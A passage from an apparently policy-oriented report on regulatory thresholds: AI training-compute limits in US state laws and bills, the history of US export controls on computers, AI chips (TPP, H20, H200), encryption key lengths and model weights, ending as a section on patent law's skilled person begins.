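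State lawmakers also adopted compute thresholds. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million and would have let a state agency set the compute figure from 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing among other things that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same compute figure.

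California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers of these models must publish certain information about them and report serious safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A developer cannot avoid these duties by showing that its model's capabilities are unremarkable, and the state cannot designate a model below the threshold as a frontier model.

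The law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend to the legislature, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions. The department must consider technological developments, scientific literature, whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The last three considerations favour compute, for the reasons Heim and Koessler gave, so the department may well conclude that compute is becoming a worse proxy and still recommend keeping it.

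New York's legislature tried to deal with distillation in the RAISE Act. The version it passed in June 2025 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train, as well as models distilled from them if the distilled model's computing cost more than $5 million. The small model in the example above would still not have been covered, because 4 × 10²⁴ operations cost roughly $3 million at 2024 prices and less now.

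Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amended act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but replaces the compute-spending test with a test of whether revenue exceeds $500 million. A developer can therefore use largely the same calculation in both states.

US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in a federal testing programme before deploying them. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it. If Congress does not pass the bill before its session ends in early January 2027, the senators will have to introduce it again.

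| Law or bill | Compute figure | Developer's size | Who can change the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵, rebuttable | Not relevant | The Commission, by delegated act |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Not relevant | The Secretary of Commerce |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | The legislature, after yearly recommendations |
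| New York, RAISE Act as amended | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million | The legislature |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | 10²⁶ | Not relevant | Congress, on a proposal from the Secretary of Energy |

Under the state laws, a model's status depends on its own training and its developer's revenue, so a competitor's release cannot change it. This gives developers certainty, but it prevents regulators from covering a model that matches the best ones with compute below the threshold. The EU's definition and its power to designate models formally allow it to cover such a model, but these are hard to use predictably without official benchmarks.

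The Commission could change its compute threshold within months, but it has no deadline for deciding whether to. California's department must give a written opinion on the state's threshold every year, but it cannot change the threshold itself. The annual deadline looks more useful so far than the power to make changes, because the Commission has left the question open since at least the summer of 2025.

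## Export controls on computers and AI chips

Training-compute thresholds are too new for anyone to know how well legislators will keep them up to date, but export law has a longer record. The US government has limited exports of computers by their speed for more than thirty years. It has raised the limit at least twelve times since 1993, usually because it thought ordinary computers had reached the old one. In October 2022 it began to limit exports of AI chips in a similar way.

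### Listing goods by technical parameters

Export controls cover weapons and also dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Governments describe dual-use goods by technical parameters, such as the precision of a machine tool or the speed of a computer, because a description of their purpose would not help a customs officer much. For example, a computer that forecasts the weather can also simulate a nuclear explosion.

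In the US, the Commerce Control List describes the products subject to export controls. Each entry has a code, such as 4A003 for computers and 3A090 for AI chips. An exporter compares the product's data sheet with the entry, then checks whether the destination, the buyer or the intended use calls for a licence. A product above the entry's technical limit can still be exported if the government grants a licence.

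The roughly 40 states in the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on a common list of dual-use goods. Each state writes the list into its own law, though the US has sometimes departed from the list.

### The computer limit from 1994 to 2006

Until 2006 the US measured computer performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). A rule in the Federal Register (1994) let exporters ship machines of up to 260 MTOPS to most countries without an individual licence. In January 1996 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration sorted countries into four tiers. Close allies in tier 1 could buy any computer, while countries such as Iran and North Korea in tier 4 could buy almost none. Most of the later argument was about tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. From 1996 on, the table shows the fastest computer an exporter could send to a civilian buyer in tier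 3 without a licence.

| Date of rule | Limit | Reason the government gave |
|---|---|---|
| February 1994 | 260 MTOPS (most countries) | A change agreed with allies |
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS | Such machines would be widely available within two years |
| August 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS | Rapid evolution of computer technology |
| March 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS | Continuing technological advances |
| October 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | Widespread commercial availability |
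| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | Widespread availability, including by linking personal computers |
| March 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | Rapid technological advances |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops (a new unit) | Foreign availability, as shown by Chinese computer clusters |

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) based the limit of 7,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) on a forecast, because the government wanted a policy that would last 18 to 24 months. The Bureau found that machines of 10,000 MTOPS or more had a significant number of strategic uses, so the 1996 limit was below the level the government considered dangerous. By August 1999 the limit was above 10,000 MTOPS, although a machine of that speed could still do everything it could do in 1996.

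Military buyers in tier 3 at first had a lower limit than civilian buyers, 2,000 MTOPS. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) raised it to 6,500 MTOPS, effective January 2000, on the ground that slower machines were too common to control. The distinction between civilian and military buyers lasted until October 2000. According to the Bureau's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), it had depended on the difference between four-processor and eight-processor computers, and by then buyers almost anywhere could convert one into the other.

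The Bureau forgot to update some figures in the regulations. Certain sensitive exports needed a special review, but computers of 500 MTOPS or less were exempt. The Bureau acknowledged in 2006 that it had repeatedly overlooked this figure while raising the main limit.

### Reports to Congress and the auditors' objections

Congress wanted more say over these increases. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998 required exporters to notify the government before shipping a computer of between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Before raising the notification threshold, the President had to send Congress a report on how widely other countries already supplied machines between the old and new thresholds, what military uses those machines had, and how those uses would affect national security. The change could take effect only 180 days after the report, but by 2001 this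 waiting period had fallen to 60 days.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, repeatedly found the reports inadequate. In February 2000, GAO testified that it could not assess the previous year's increase because no law or regulation defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable", the terms the government had used to justify it.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) examined the increase in the export limit to 190,000 MTOPS. The President's report had predicted that servers of about this speed, each with 32 Intel Itanium processors, would be widely available by early 2002, and named ten manufacturers. GAO contacted all ten and found that only one, Unisys, was making them. The prediction had come from the computer industry, which had asked for the higher limit. The Commerce Department could have formally assessed whether buyers could get comparable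 goods in sufficient quantity from outside the US (a "foreign availability assessment"), but senior officials told GAO that they lacked the resources.

The Defense Department officials who prepared the President's report told GAO that the government had based the new limit on the market and on what the administration thought it could control, not on what the computers could do for a foreign army. Computers at or below the limit met 98 per cent of the Defense Department's own military computing needs.

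An earlier audit, GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), made the better argument for a higher limit. It called the whole system ineffective because buyers could link many small, uncontrolled computers into a cluster. Clusters of readily available parts had already reached about 70,000 MTOPS, when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. One of the clusters GAO pictured was at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country.

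GAO's two complaints are compatible because clusters made a low limit less useful but were an imperfect substitute for a ready-made supercomputer. Officials at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory told GAO that a cluster was easier to build than to run, since without a manufacturer's software the staff had to do everything by hand. By raising the limit early, the US let tier 3 countries buy computers they had found difficult to make themselves.

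The duty to report could delay an increase, though it stopped none of those in the table. In December 2009 the Wassenaar states agreed to raise the computer limit. The Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2009 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2010) put the other agreed changes into American law and left this one for a separate rule. The President sent the report to Congress in February 2011, and the new limit followed in June, a year and a half after the agreement. Further increases came in 2012, 2014 and 2016.

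### A new unit in 2006

By 2000 the officials and manufacturers GAO consulted agreed that MTOPS was out of date. The Bureau, by then renamed the Bureau of Industry and Security, explained the problems in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The old formula counted operations on short numbers, which cheap processors could by then perform in large quantities for sound and video. Counting these operations could double an ordinary machine's apparent power for scientific work. The formula also underrated vector computers, which apply one instruction to a list of numbers at once and were more valuable for military research.

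The replacement, adjusted peak performance (APP), counts only operations on 64-bit floating-point numbers, the long format that scientific simulations need. Its unit is the weighted teraflops (WT). If *V* is the combined speed of a computer's vector processors and *N* that of its other processors, both in trillions of operations per second, then

APP = 0.9*V* + 0.3*N*.

An ordinary computer therefore reached the new limit of 0.75 WT at 2.5 trillion operations per second, and a vector computer at about 0.83 trillion. The Bureau based the weights on tests of how well each type performed in practice and described the 0.3 weight as a rough approximation.

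The change of unit also raised the limit. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that 28 of the 29 computers the Commerce Department had licensed for tier 3 since 2002 would no longer need a licence. GAO could not work out why the agencies had chosen 0.75, because the agencies had not written down their steps. They replied that they had compared the published list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers with their own tests, but did not document how many machines they compared.

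A better formula can become outdated too. In 2006 the Bureau thought that counting operations on short numbers complicated the calculation "with no offsetting benefit to national security". Neural networks later turned out to run well on short numbers, and chip designers built processors that perform enormous quantities of 16-bit and 8-bit operations. A formula that counted only 64-bit arithmetic missed most of what made these chips valuable, so the government needed another measure for AI.

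### Total processing performance

In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. According to its later rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau wanted to prevent certain foreign military and intelligence services from developing advanced AI and weapons modelling, which they could use for military planning, autonomous weapons and surveillance. The next administration chose not to enforce the 2025 rule.

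The measure of a chip's speed is now called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation.

Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, performs up to 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992. It performs up to 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and 624 × 8 is also 4,992. Multiplying by the bit length prevents a chip from looking faster just because it works on shorter numbers, which was a fault of MTOPS. If the results differ between bit lengths, the highest one counts.

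| Chip | 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Multiple of 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 trillion | 4,992 | 1.04 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 trillion | 2,368 | 0.49 |
| Nvidia H200 | 990 trillion | about 15,800 | 3.3 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 trillion | 36,000 | 7.5 |

The 2022 rule applied to chips that scored at least 4,800 on this measure and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The data rate mattered because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. The A100 met both conditions, with a data rate of exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

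### Chips made to fit the rule

Within weeks Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of the A100 whose connection to other chips ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. It calculated just as fast but did not meet the second condition. Nvidia later modified its next chip, the H100, in much the same way and sold it as the H800. Slower connections make large training runs less efficient, but engineers can partly compensate by arranging the work so that the chips exchange less data.

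In October 2023 the Bureau removed the connection speed from the definition, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to meet it. The Bureau also added a measure called performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its silicon in square millimetres. Without this measure, a manufacturer could have avoided the threshold by cutting a powerful chip into smaller ones and selling more of them. Half an A100, for example, would have a TPP of only 2,496, but its density would be the same as that of the whole chip, which has an area of 826 square millimetres and a density of about 6.0. Under the new rule, a data-centre chip needed a licence if it had a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.

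The Bureau also created a lower band. An exporter had to notify the government before sending a data-centre chip to China if the chip reached 2,400 TPP with a density of at least 1.6, or 1,600 TPP with a density of at least 3.2. These overlapping limits were hard to draft, and less than six months later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) corrected errors in the 2023 rules.

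Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below all of these limits. Its TPP was 148 × 16 = 2,368, which was 1.3 per cent under the first limit of the lower band, and its performance density was about 2.9, below 3.2. The H20 was poorly suited to training large models, but it ran finished models well because it reads its memory faster than the H100 does, and memory speed largely determines how fast a chip can generate text. Neither TPP nor performance density measures memory speed.

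### Licences for the H20 and H200

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, although the chip was still below the limits, which had not changed. The government used its power to impose a licence requirement by letter, and the public learned of it because Nvidia had to inform its investors. The requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory or connection speed. In July the government said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue. Chinese authorities then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

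President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200, which has more than six times the H20's TPP, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 per cent. A January 2026 rule made this a general policy. The Bureau had refused applications for such chips by default, but it would now consider each application on its merits if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The Bureau seems to have chosen the TPP limit to fit products on the market, since AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900. Sales of a chip to China also had to stay below half of its US sales.

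The head of the Bureau pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people quoted in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. More Chinese buyers had licences by July, but deliveries were still negligible, according to Levi Li (2026) in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, after China began granting its own import licences case by case. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company can apparently buy up to 100,000 under its American licence but must keep most of them outside mainland China.

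### Counting whole data centres

Chinese developers can rent computing power from data centres in other countries, and limits on shipments to China do not prevent this. The Bureau put an interim rule into force on 19 November 2026 to deal with such remote access.

According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP in total to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that share work through a network count as one. The rule applies worldwide, and it covers chips a data centre already owns if the centre later starts to serve such customers. Existing providers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia,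 Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the US government fears sellers will pass them on to China, though American companies can be exempt.

By adding up the chips in linked data centres, the Bureau has dealt with a version of the problem that GAO described in 2000, when buyers combined small computers to get round a limit on large ones. The new figure corresponds to about 760 H200s, or about 330 of the faster B200s. It is still generous to a patient customer. Since 12,000,000 TPP equals 750,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, a customer that used it at 40 per cent of full speed for a year could perform about

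0.4 × (7.5 × 10¹⁷) × (3.15 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is just below the EU's threshold for a model with systemic risk. The rule is open for comment until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the important issues to include its threshold and its method of adding up.

### Progress, redesign and policy

The set of goods that can cross a border freely has changed for three different reasons, and each needs a different response from regulators.

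As chips improve, everyday products exceed fixed performance limits. In 2020, a TPP of 4,800 indicated an expensive data-centre chip. By October 2022, Nvidia was selling a graphics card for gamers, the RTX 4090, with a TPP of about 5,280. The card fell outside the 2022 rule only because its connections were too slow, and it needed a licence for China once the Bureau dropped the connection-speed condition. Progress can also make a limit meaningless. In 2006, the Bureau still had a separate anti-terrorism limit of 6 MTOPS, about the speed of Intel's 386 processor from 1985, and simply converted it into the new unit.

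Redesign has the opposite effect, because manufacturers adapt their chips to the legal threshold. How far this defeats the rule depends on what performance the buyer loses. The A800 had a third less connection speed than the A100 but the same processing speed, so the 2022 rule achieved little against it. The H20 had less than a sixth of the H100's processing speed. This was closer to compliance than to evasion for training, since Chinese customers got a much weaker chip. But the redesign also exposed a gap in how TPP measures a chip's usefulness for running models, which changing the TPP limit would not have closed.

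Policy explains most of what happened to the H20 and the H200. In 2025 the government blocked the H20, whose TPP was half the main limit, and in 2026 it licensed the H200, whose TPP was more than three times the limit. No advance in technology between those decisions made the H200 less useful to an army. Updating the limit would not have prevented these reversals, because the government was weighing sales, diplomacy and security differently from month to month.

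Only ordinary progress changes what a definition covers without an obvious sign. A redesigned chip is a new product that regulators can examine, and a policy decision normally produces a document. The letter about the H20 was nearly an exception because the Bureau did not publish it.

### Whether a fixed limit becomes stricter or weaker

If an export limit stays fixed while the best chips improve, buyers restricted to chips below the limit fall further behind. In 2023 an American laboratory could buy H100s, which have almost seven times the total processing performance (TPP) of an H20. With B200s the ratio rose to 15 under the same limit. Restricted buyers also miss out on falling prices. At the rate Epoch AI measured, a dollar buys 49 per cent more chip performance each year, so after four years a laboratory that can buy only the old chips gets about a fifth as much performance per dollar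 as one that can buy new ones.

Critics argue that foreign suppliers and more efficient methods make fixed limits obsolete. The history of computer export controls supports the argument about suppliers less than the government claimed. GAO concluded in September 1998 that tier 3 countries could not freely buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers, and American manufacturers reported no sales lost to foreign competitors in those countries. The limits became hard to enforce mainly because mass-produced parts, many of them American, became fast enough for buyers to build clusters from them.

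AI chips are harder to replace because the US has also restricted the equipment for making them since 2022. Even so, James reports that domestic chips dominated the Chinese market by August 2026. Chinese manufacturers can therefore supply many customers, but their market share doesn't show that their chips match Nvidia's, because Beijing was also holding back imports. The controls also helped these manufacturers by removing their strongest competitor. Tightening a limit to preserve a country's lead may therefore make the limit ineffective sooner.

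Gains in training efficiency are the more serious challenge to a fixed limit. Suppose two laboratories have the same number of chips, but one uses H20s and the other uses B200s, which gives the second 15 times the computing speed. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, which was Anson Ho's best guess, the H20 laboratory can match the B200 laboratory's current model after about 14 months. At the ends of Ho's range, it would take between eight months and almost four years. This assumes that new methods reach both laboratories at once. If the chip gap then doubled to 30, the delay at the middle rate would grow only from 14 to 18 months. A fixed limit does become stricter as the frontier advances, but the delay it causes grows slowly.

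Such a delay may be enough if the aim is to stay ahead, but not if the aim is to permanently deny someone a particular ability, such as simulating a weapon. The same is true of thresholds that follow the frontier.

In 2006 the Defense Department pointed out that computers last three to six years and that many of those already exported were becoming obsolete. GAO answered that a computer the US no longer finds useful may still have military value for another country. GAO's argument was stronger where the danger lay in a fixed task, such as designing nuclear weapons. In 2001 the US agency in charge of nuclear weapons concluded that 10,000 MTOPS would be of significant use to China's weapons designers. The government had called that level strategic in 1996, but by 2001 exporters could send China a computer more than eight times as fast without a licence.

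## Export controls on encryption and model weights

Encryption software and AI model weights, unlike chips, can cross borders as files, and anyone with one copy can make more at almost no cost. Restricting their export achieves little once foreigners can get something equally good elsewhere. For most of the 1990s, the US set a fixed numerical limit on encryption exports. In January 2025 it adopted a limit for AI models that would have risen as the best downloadable model improved.

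### Key lengths in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. A key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. An attacker who knows no shortcut has to try the keys one by one, so key length is a natural measure of strength.

Until the end of 1996, US law treated most encryption software as a munition. From 1992, the State Department readily approved exports of products with keys of up to 40 bits, because American intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages. In August 1995, a French student searched for eight days on about 120 workstations and found a 40-bit key used by the export version of Netscape's web browser. In January 1997, a graduate student at Berkeley found another 40-bit key in three and a half hours. By then the government had begun to allow 56-bit exports, but only by companies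 that promised to add a way for the authorities to recover keys.

DES, the US government's encryption standard since 1977, used 56-bit keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, showed how weak these keys were by finding one in 56 hours. It used a machine it had built for less than $250,000, which tested about 90 billion keys a second. The table shows how long the machine would take to try every key of a given length. On average, it would find the right key in half that time.

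| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 9 days |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 6.5 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²⁰ years |

The government dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products at the end of 1998, when a civil liberties group could already break them. In January 2000 it let companies export retail products with keys of any length to almost every country after a single technical review.

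### From strength to weakness

The limit on encryption exports did more damage than an outdated limit on computer exports, which left foreign buyers with slow machines that still worked. A 56-bit encryption product no longer protects data once attackers can search all the keys. Yet 56 bits was the longest key that American companies could freely sell abroad, although seven well-known cryptographers had recommended in January 1996 that new systems use at least 75 bits, or at least 90 if the data had to stay secret for 20 years.

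The old limits kept causing harm after the government relaxed them. Many web servers still supported 512-bit "export-grade" RSA keys for old browsers. In 2015 researchers found that an attacker could trick modern browsers into accepting one of these keys, then break it with about $100 of rented computing. The factoring records of September 2026 were for numbers much longer than 512 bits.

As of January 2025, the entry for encryption products in American export law still covered ordinary ciphers with keys longer than 56 bits and systems like RSA with keys longer than 512 bits. In the 1990s, these thresholds separated strong encryption from encryption the government would tolerate abroad. Nearly all encryption worth using now exceeds them, and weaker encryption is already broken, so what a company can export depends on exemptions. For instance, mass-market products move to a less restrictive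 entry once classified, and the original entry excludes equipment limited to banking. For post-quantum encryption, the drafters used a list of the underlying mathematical problems rather than key length.

Elsewhere key length has become a minimum, as in the Massachusetts breach law, which uses it to exclude encryption that is too weak.

### What others can already get

American export law has an older way to account for substitutes, called foreign availability. Under the Export Administration Act of 1979, the Commerce Department could find that a restricted country could get items of comparable quality from outside the US, in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective. The licence requirement then had to end unless the President decided that ending it would harm national security. In that case, the government was supposed to negotiate with the supplying countries. In July 1989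 the department used this procedure to allow sales of personal computers like IBM's AT to the Soviet bloc, over the Defense Department's objections.

Encryption companies had good evidence for a similar finding of foreign availability. In June 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, at least 167 of which used strong methods. But President Clinton's Executive Order 13026 of November 1996, which moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list, had already made the foreign availability provisions inapplicable to it. The order gave two reasons: exports could do harm even where comparable foreign products existed, and courts could not examine the facts without exposing secrets. The first reason had some merit, because a little-known foreign program hindered American intelligence less than strong encryption in every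 copy of a popular browser.

A related exclusion covers published items, wherever they come from. Export regulations generally do not apply to information anyone can obtain, since a licence cannot keep it from a foreign reader. The US government at first refused to extend this reasoning to encryption software. In 1994 the State Department decided that the American engineer Phil Karn could export a textbook containing encryption code but needed a licence for a disk with the same code. Supporters of PGP, a program for encrypting email, later printed its source code as books, shipped them to Europe and scanned the pages. Since 2000, people have been allowed to post encryption source code online after notifying the government.

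### The control on model weights

Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model and remove its safeguards. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's AI Diffusion rule added weights to the Commerce Control List as entry 4E091, which covered "'Parameters' for an artificial intelligence model trained utilizing 10²⁶ or more 'operations.'"

Exporters would have needed a licence to export the weights to any destination, except that companies based in a group of 18 allies and partners could have received them without one if they met security conditions. The Bureau would normally have refused licences for destinations outside that group. It chose this strict policy because a terrorist group that obtained the weights once could keep the model's abilities permanently. The rule also covered models trained abroad on chips made with American technology, but it did not stop foreigners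 from using a model over the internet.

Two notes limited the entry. Note 1 excluded published weights. The Bureau knew of no open-weight model above 10²⁶ operations, and it judged that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks "for now". The entry also did not cover the weights of a published model that someone had trained further, unless the extra training exceeded both 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations and a quarter of the number set by Note 2.

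Note 2 made the baseline move. It excluded any model that took fewer operations than it would take to train one "as capable, according to an aggregate of widely used benchmarks" as the best published model. The calculation had to assume the most efficient published training methods. If *M* is the resulting number, a closed model needed a licence only if its training operations reached

the larger of 10²⁶ and *M*.

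The Bureau reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when a more powerful one was free. It gave a similar reason for not setting the threshold below 10²⁶ operations, since foreign developers already supplied models below that level.

As methods improve, matching the same published model takes fewer operations. Without Note 2, *M* would therefore have fallen, and models that no longer needed licences would have needed them again. The note provided that the number "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements".

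### One release and five closed models

Suppose five American companies each have a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The best open-weight model scores 50 on a combined benchmark index, and matching it with the best published methods would take 6 × 10²⁵ operations. The limit is therefore 10²⁶, and all five closed models need licences. A Chinese laboratory then publishes a model that scores 70, and the US government calculates that matching it would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

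| Closed model | Training operations | Index score | Licence needed under Note 2? | Weaker than the open model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 58 | No | Yes |
| B | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | 64 | No | Yes |
| C | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 74 | No | No |
| D | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 67 | Yes | Yes |
| E | 6 × 10²⁶ | 85 | Yes | No |

After the release, the control no longer applies to models A, B and C, although neither the models nor the text of the rule has changed. Two of the results do not fit the purpose of the exclusion. Model C is more capable than the open model because its developer uses efficient, secret methods, but the developer can now send it anywhere that other export rules allow. Model D is weaker than a model anyone can download, but it still needs a licence because its developer trained it inefficiently.

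The Bureau's explanation of the rule described the exclusion more simply, as covering closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model". That description would exempt A, B and D. The entry itself compares numbers of operations, probably because a company can use a number to find out before training whether its model will need a licence.

For the same reason, not every open release would have raised the limit. Suppose that a year later another laboratory publishes a model with a score of 76, but better methods mean that matching it takes only 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The limit stays at 3 × 10²⁶, and model D still needs a licence. An open model that anyone could match with fewer than 10²⁶ operations would also have had no effect, however capable it was. The limit depended on the size of the training run needed to match the best open model, which may not grow even when open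 models improve quickly.

### Who would have made the comparison

The US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested models, and the Department of Energy were to provide technical opinions. An exporter could classify its own model using those opinions or guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security, if either had been published. Otherwise, it could ask the Bureau to classify the model.

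An official opinion would have had a date, so a company could have shown that it was entitled to export on a given day. But the opinion would have been hard to produce, because the entry did not name the benchmarks, explain how to combine them or set a deadline for updating the result after a new release. The government would also have had to estimate the cost of a hypothetical training run that used the best published methods to match the open model.

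Such estimates are imprecise. Epoch AI's estimates from benchmark scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. In the example, an error of that size would put *M* anywhere between about 1.4 × 10²⁶ and 6.6 × 10²⁶. The Chinese release would free only model A from controls at the lower figure, and all five models at the higher one.

### Objections to the moving limit

A foreign competitor could have lifted an American control by publishing a model. That is sensible if the published and controlled models are interchangeable, because the licence requirement then costs American companies sales and protects nobody. But an aggregate of benchmarks measures general ability, so Note 2 would have exempted Model A even if it were worse than the open model at mathematics and translation but much better at designing pathogens. The government could have addressed this with a separate test for the few abilities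 that worried it most, though it would have had to run the test on every model near the limit.

American companies could also have lifted the control themselves by publishing their weights. Under Note 1, a company that was refused a licence to send its weights to one bank in Brazil could still have published them worldwide. Few companies would give away their best model to avoid the control, but a company with several models might publish one and so raise the limit for the rest.

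Unlike 4E091, the older test of foreign availability counts only sources outside the US, so an American company's own release would not have helped it. The older test can also count closed foreign products, which 4E091 ignored. If a foreign company had sold copies of an excellent closed model to anyone who paid, Note 2 would have kept the limit where it was. Sufficient quantity was hard to prove for computers, but it is easy to prove for published weights because one copy is enough, so nearly all the difficulty is in judging whether the quality is comparable.

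The number of training operations is a poor measure of a model's quality when developers use different methods, as models C and D illustrate. The Bureau said that compute correlates with performance "given a fixed model architecture", but competing laboratories with secret methods do not meet that condition. The Bureau added that it would consider better measures as they became available.

Exporters cannot check how much compute other developers used. This is a serious problem for thresholds tied to the largest training run, but a less serious one for Note 2, because anyone can download an open-weight model and test it. The problem arose when companies had to count their own operations. If more than 10 per cent of a model's training used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the company had to add the operations spent generating that data. If the other model's weights were also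 unpublished, the company had to add the operations used to train that model.

This approach was stricter on distillation than the European Commission's, which leaves out the compute used to train the teacher model. A student model trained with 4 × 10²⁴ operations would have counted as more than 10²⁶ if it had learned mainly from one large closed model. But a company that bought the outputs of a rival's closed model would not have known how much compute to add.

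### Abandoned in 2025, repealed in 2026

Nobody ever had to apply 4E091, because the Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to begin complying, that it would not enforce the rule. It called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive". Two versions of the press release differ on whether the rescission was "announced" or "initiated".

The difference mattered because the department had not yet repealed anything. In a legal decision of 12 May, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), GAO found that the rule remained in effect and that the policy of not enforcing it was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. Companies were therefore relying on a press release to ignore a binding licence requirement. The formal repeal came on 19 November 2026 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing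 Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which limits the computing power data centres may provide to Chinese companies. As Morrison Foerster point out, the new rule keeps some of the 2025 provisions on chips but removes 4E091.

Before the repeal, the government had already restricted two models by other means. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence for any export of its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department had used the same kind of company-specific letter for Nvidia's H20 chip. The 2025 rule did not restrict online access and exempted foreign employees of American companies, but the letter required a licence to give access to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down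 Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the company switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all customers to be sure of complying.

The department withdrew the requirement on 30 June, after a review of the national security concerns described in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026) quotes the second letter's statement that a licence was "no longer required".

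A restriction that names two products cannot change unnoticed, and a competitor's release cannot lift it. But other developers cannot tell from it whether their next model will be restricted too, whereas under 4E091 a company could have compared its training run with a published threshold. By October the administration had a wider framework for AI models but had not published it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the framework a de facto licensing system and notes that it is unclear which models it covers.

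## The skilled person in patent law

Patent law, like the foreign availability test for exports, considers what people could get anyway. A patent lets its owner stop others from making or selling an invention, usually for up to 20 years. The public gains little from granting that right over something the field would soon have produced through ordinary work. An invention must therefore be new and useful, and it must not have been obvious to a "person skilled in the art", an imagined practitioner with ordinary ability and the normal tools of the field.

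In 1851 the US Supreme Court invalidated a patent on doorknobs made of clay or porcelain instead of metal or wood, because it regarded the change as the work of a skilful mechanic. Congress wrote a version of this test into the Patent Act in 1952 but did not define ordinary skill. The standard of the skilled person therefore rises as better tools let ordinary practitioners do more, and fewer inventions qualify for a patent.

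### The American and European tests

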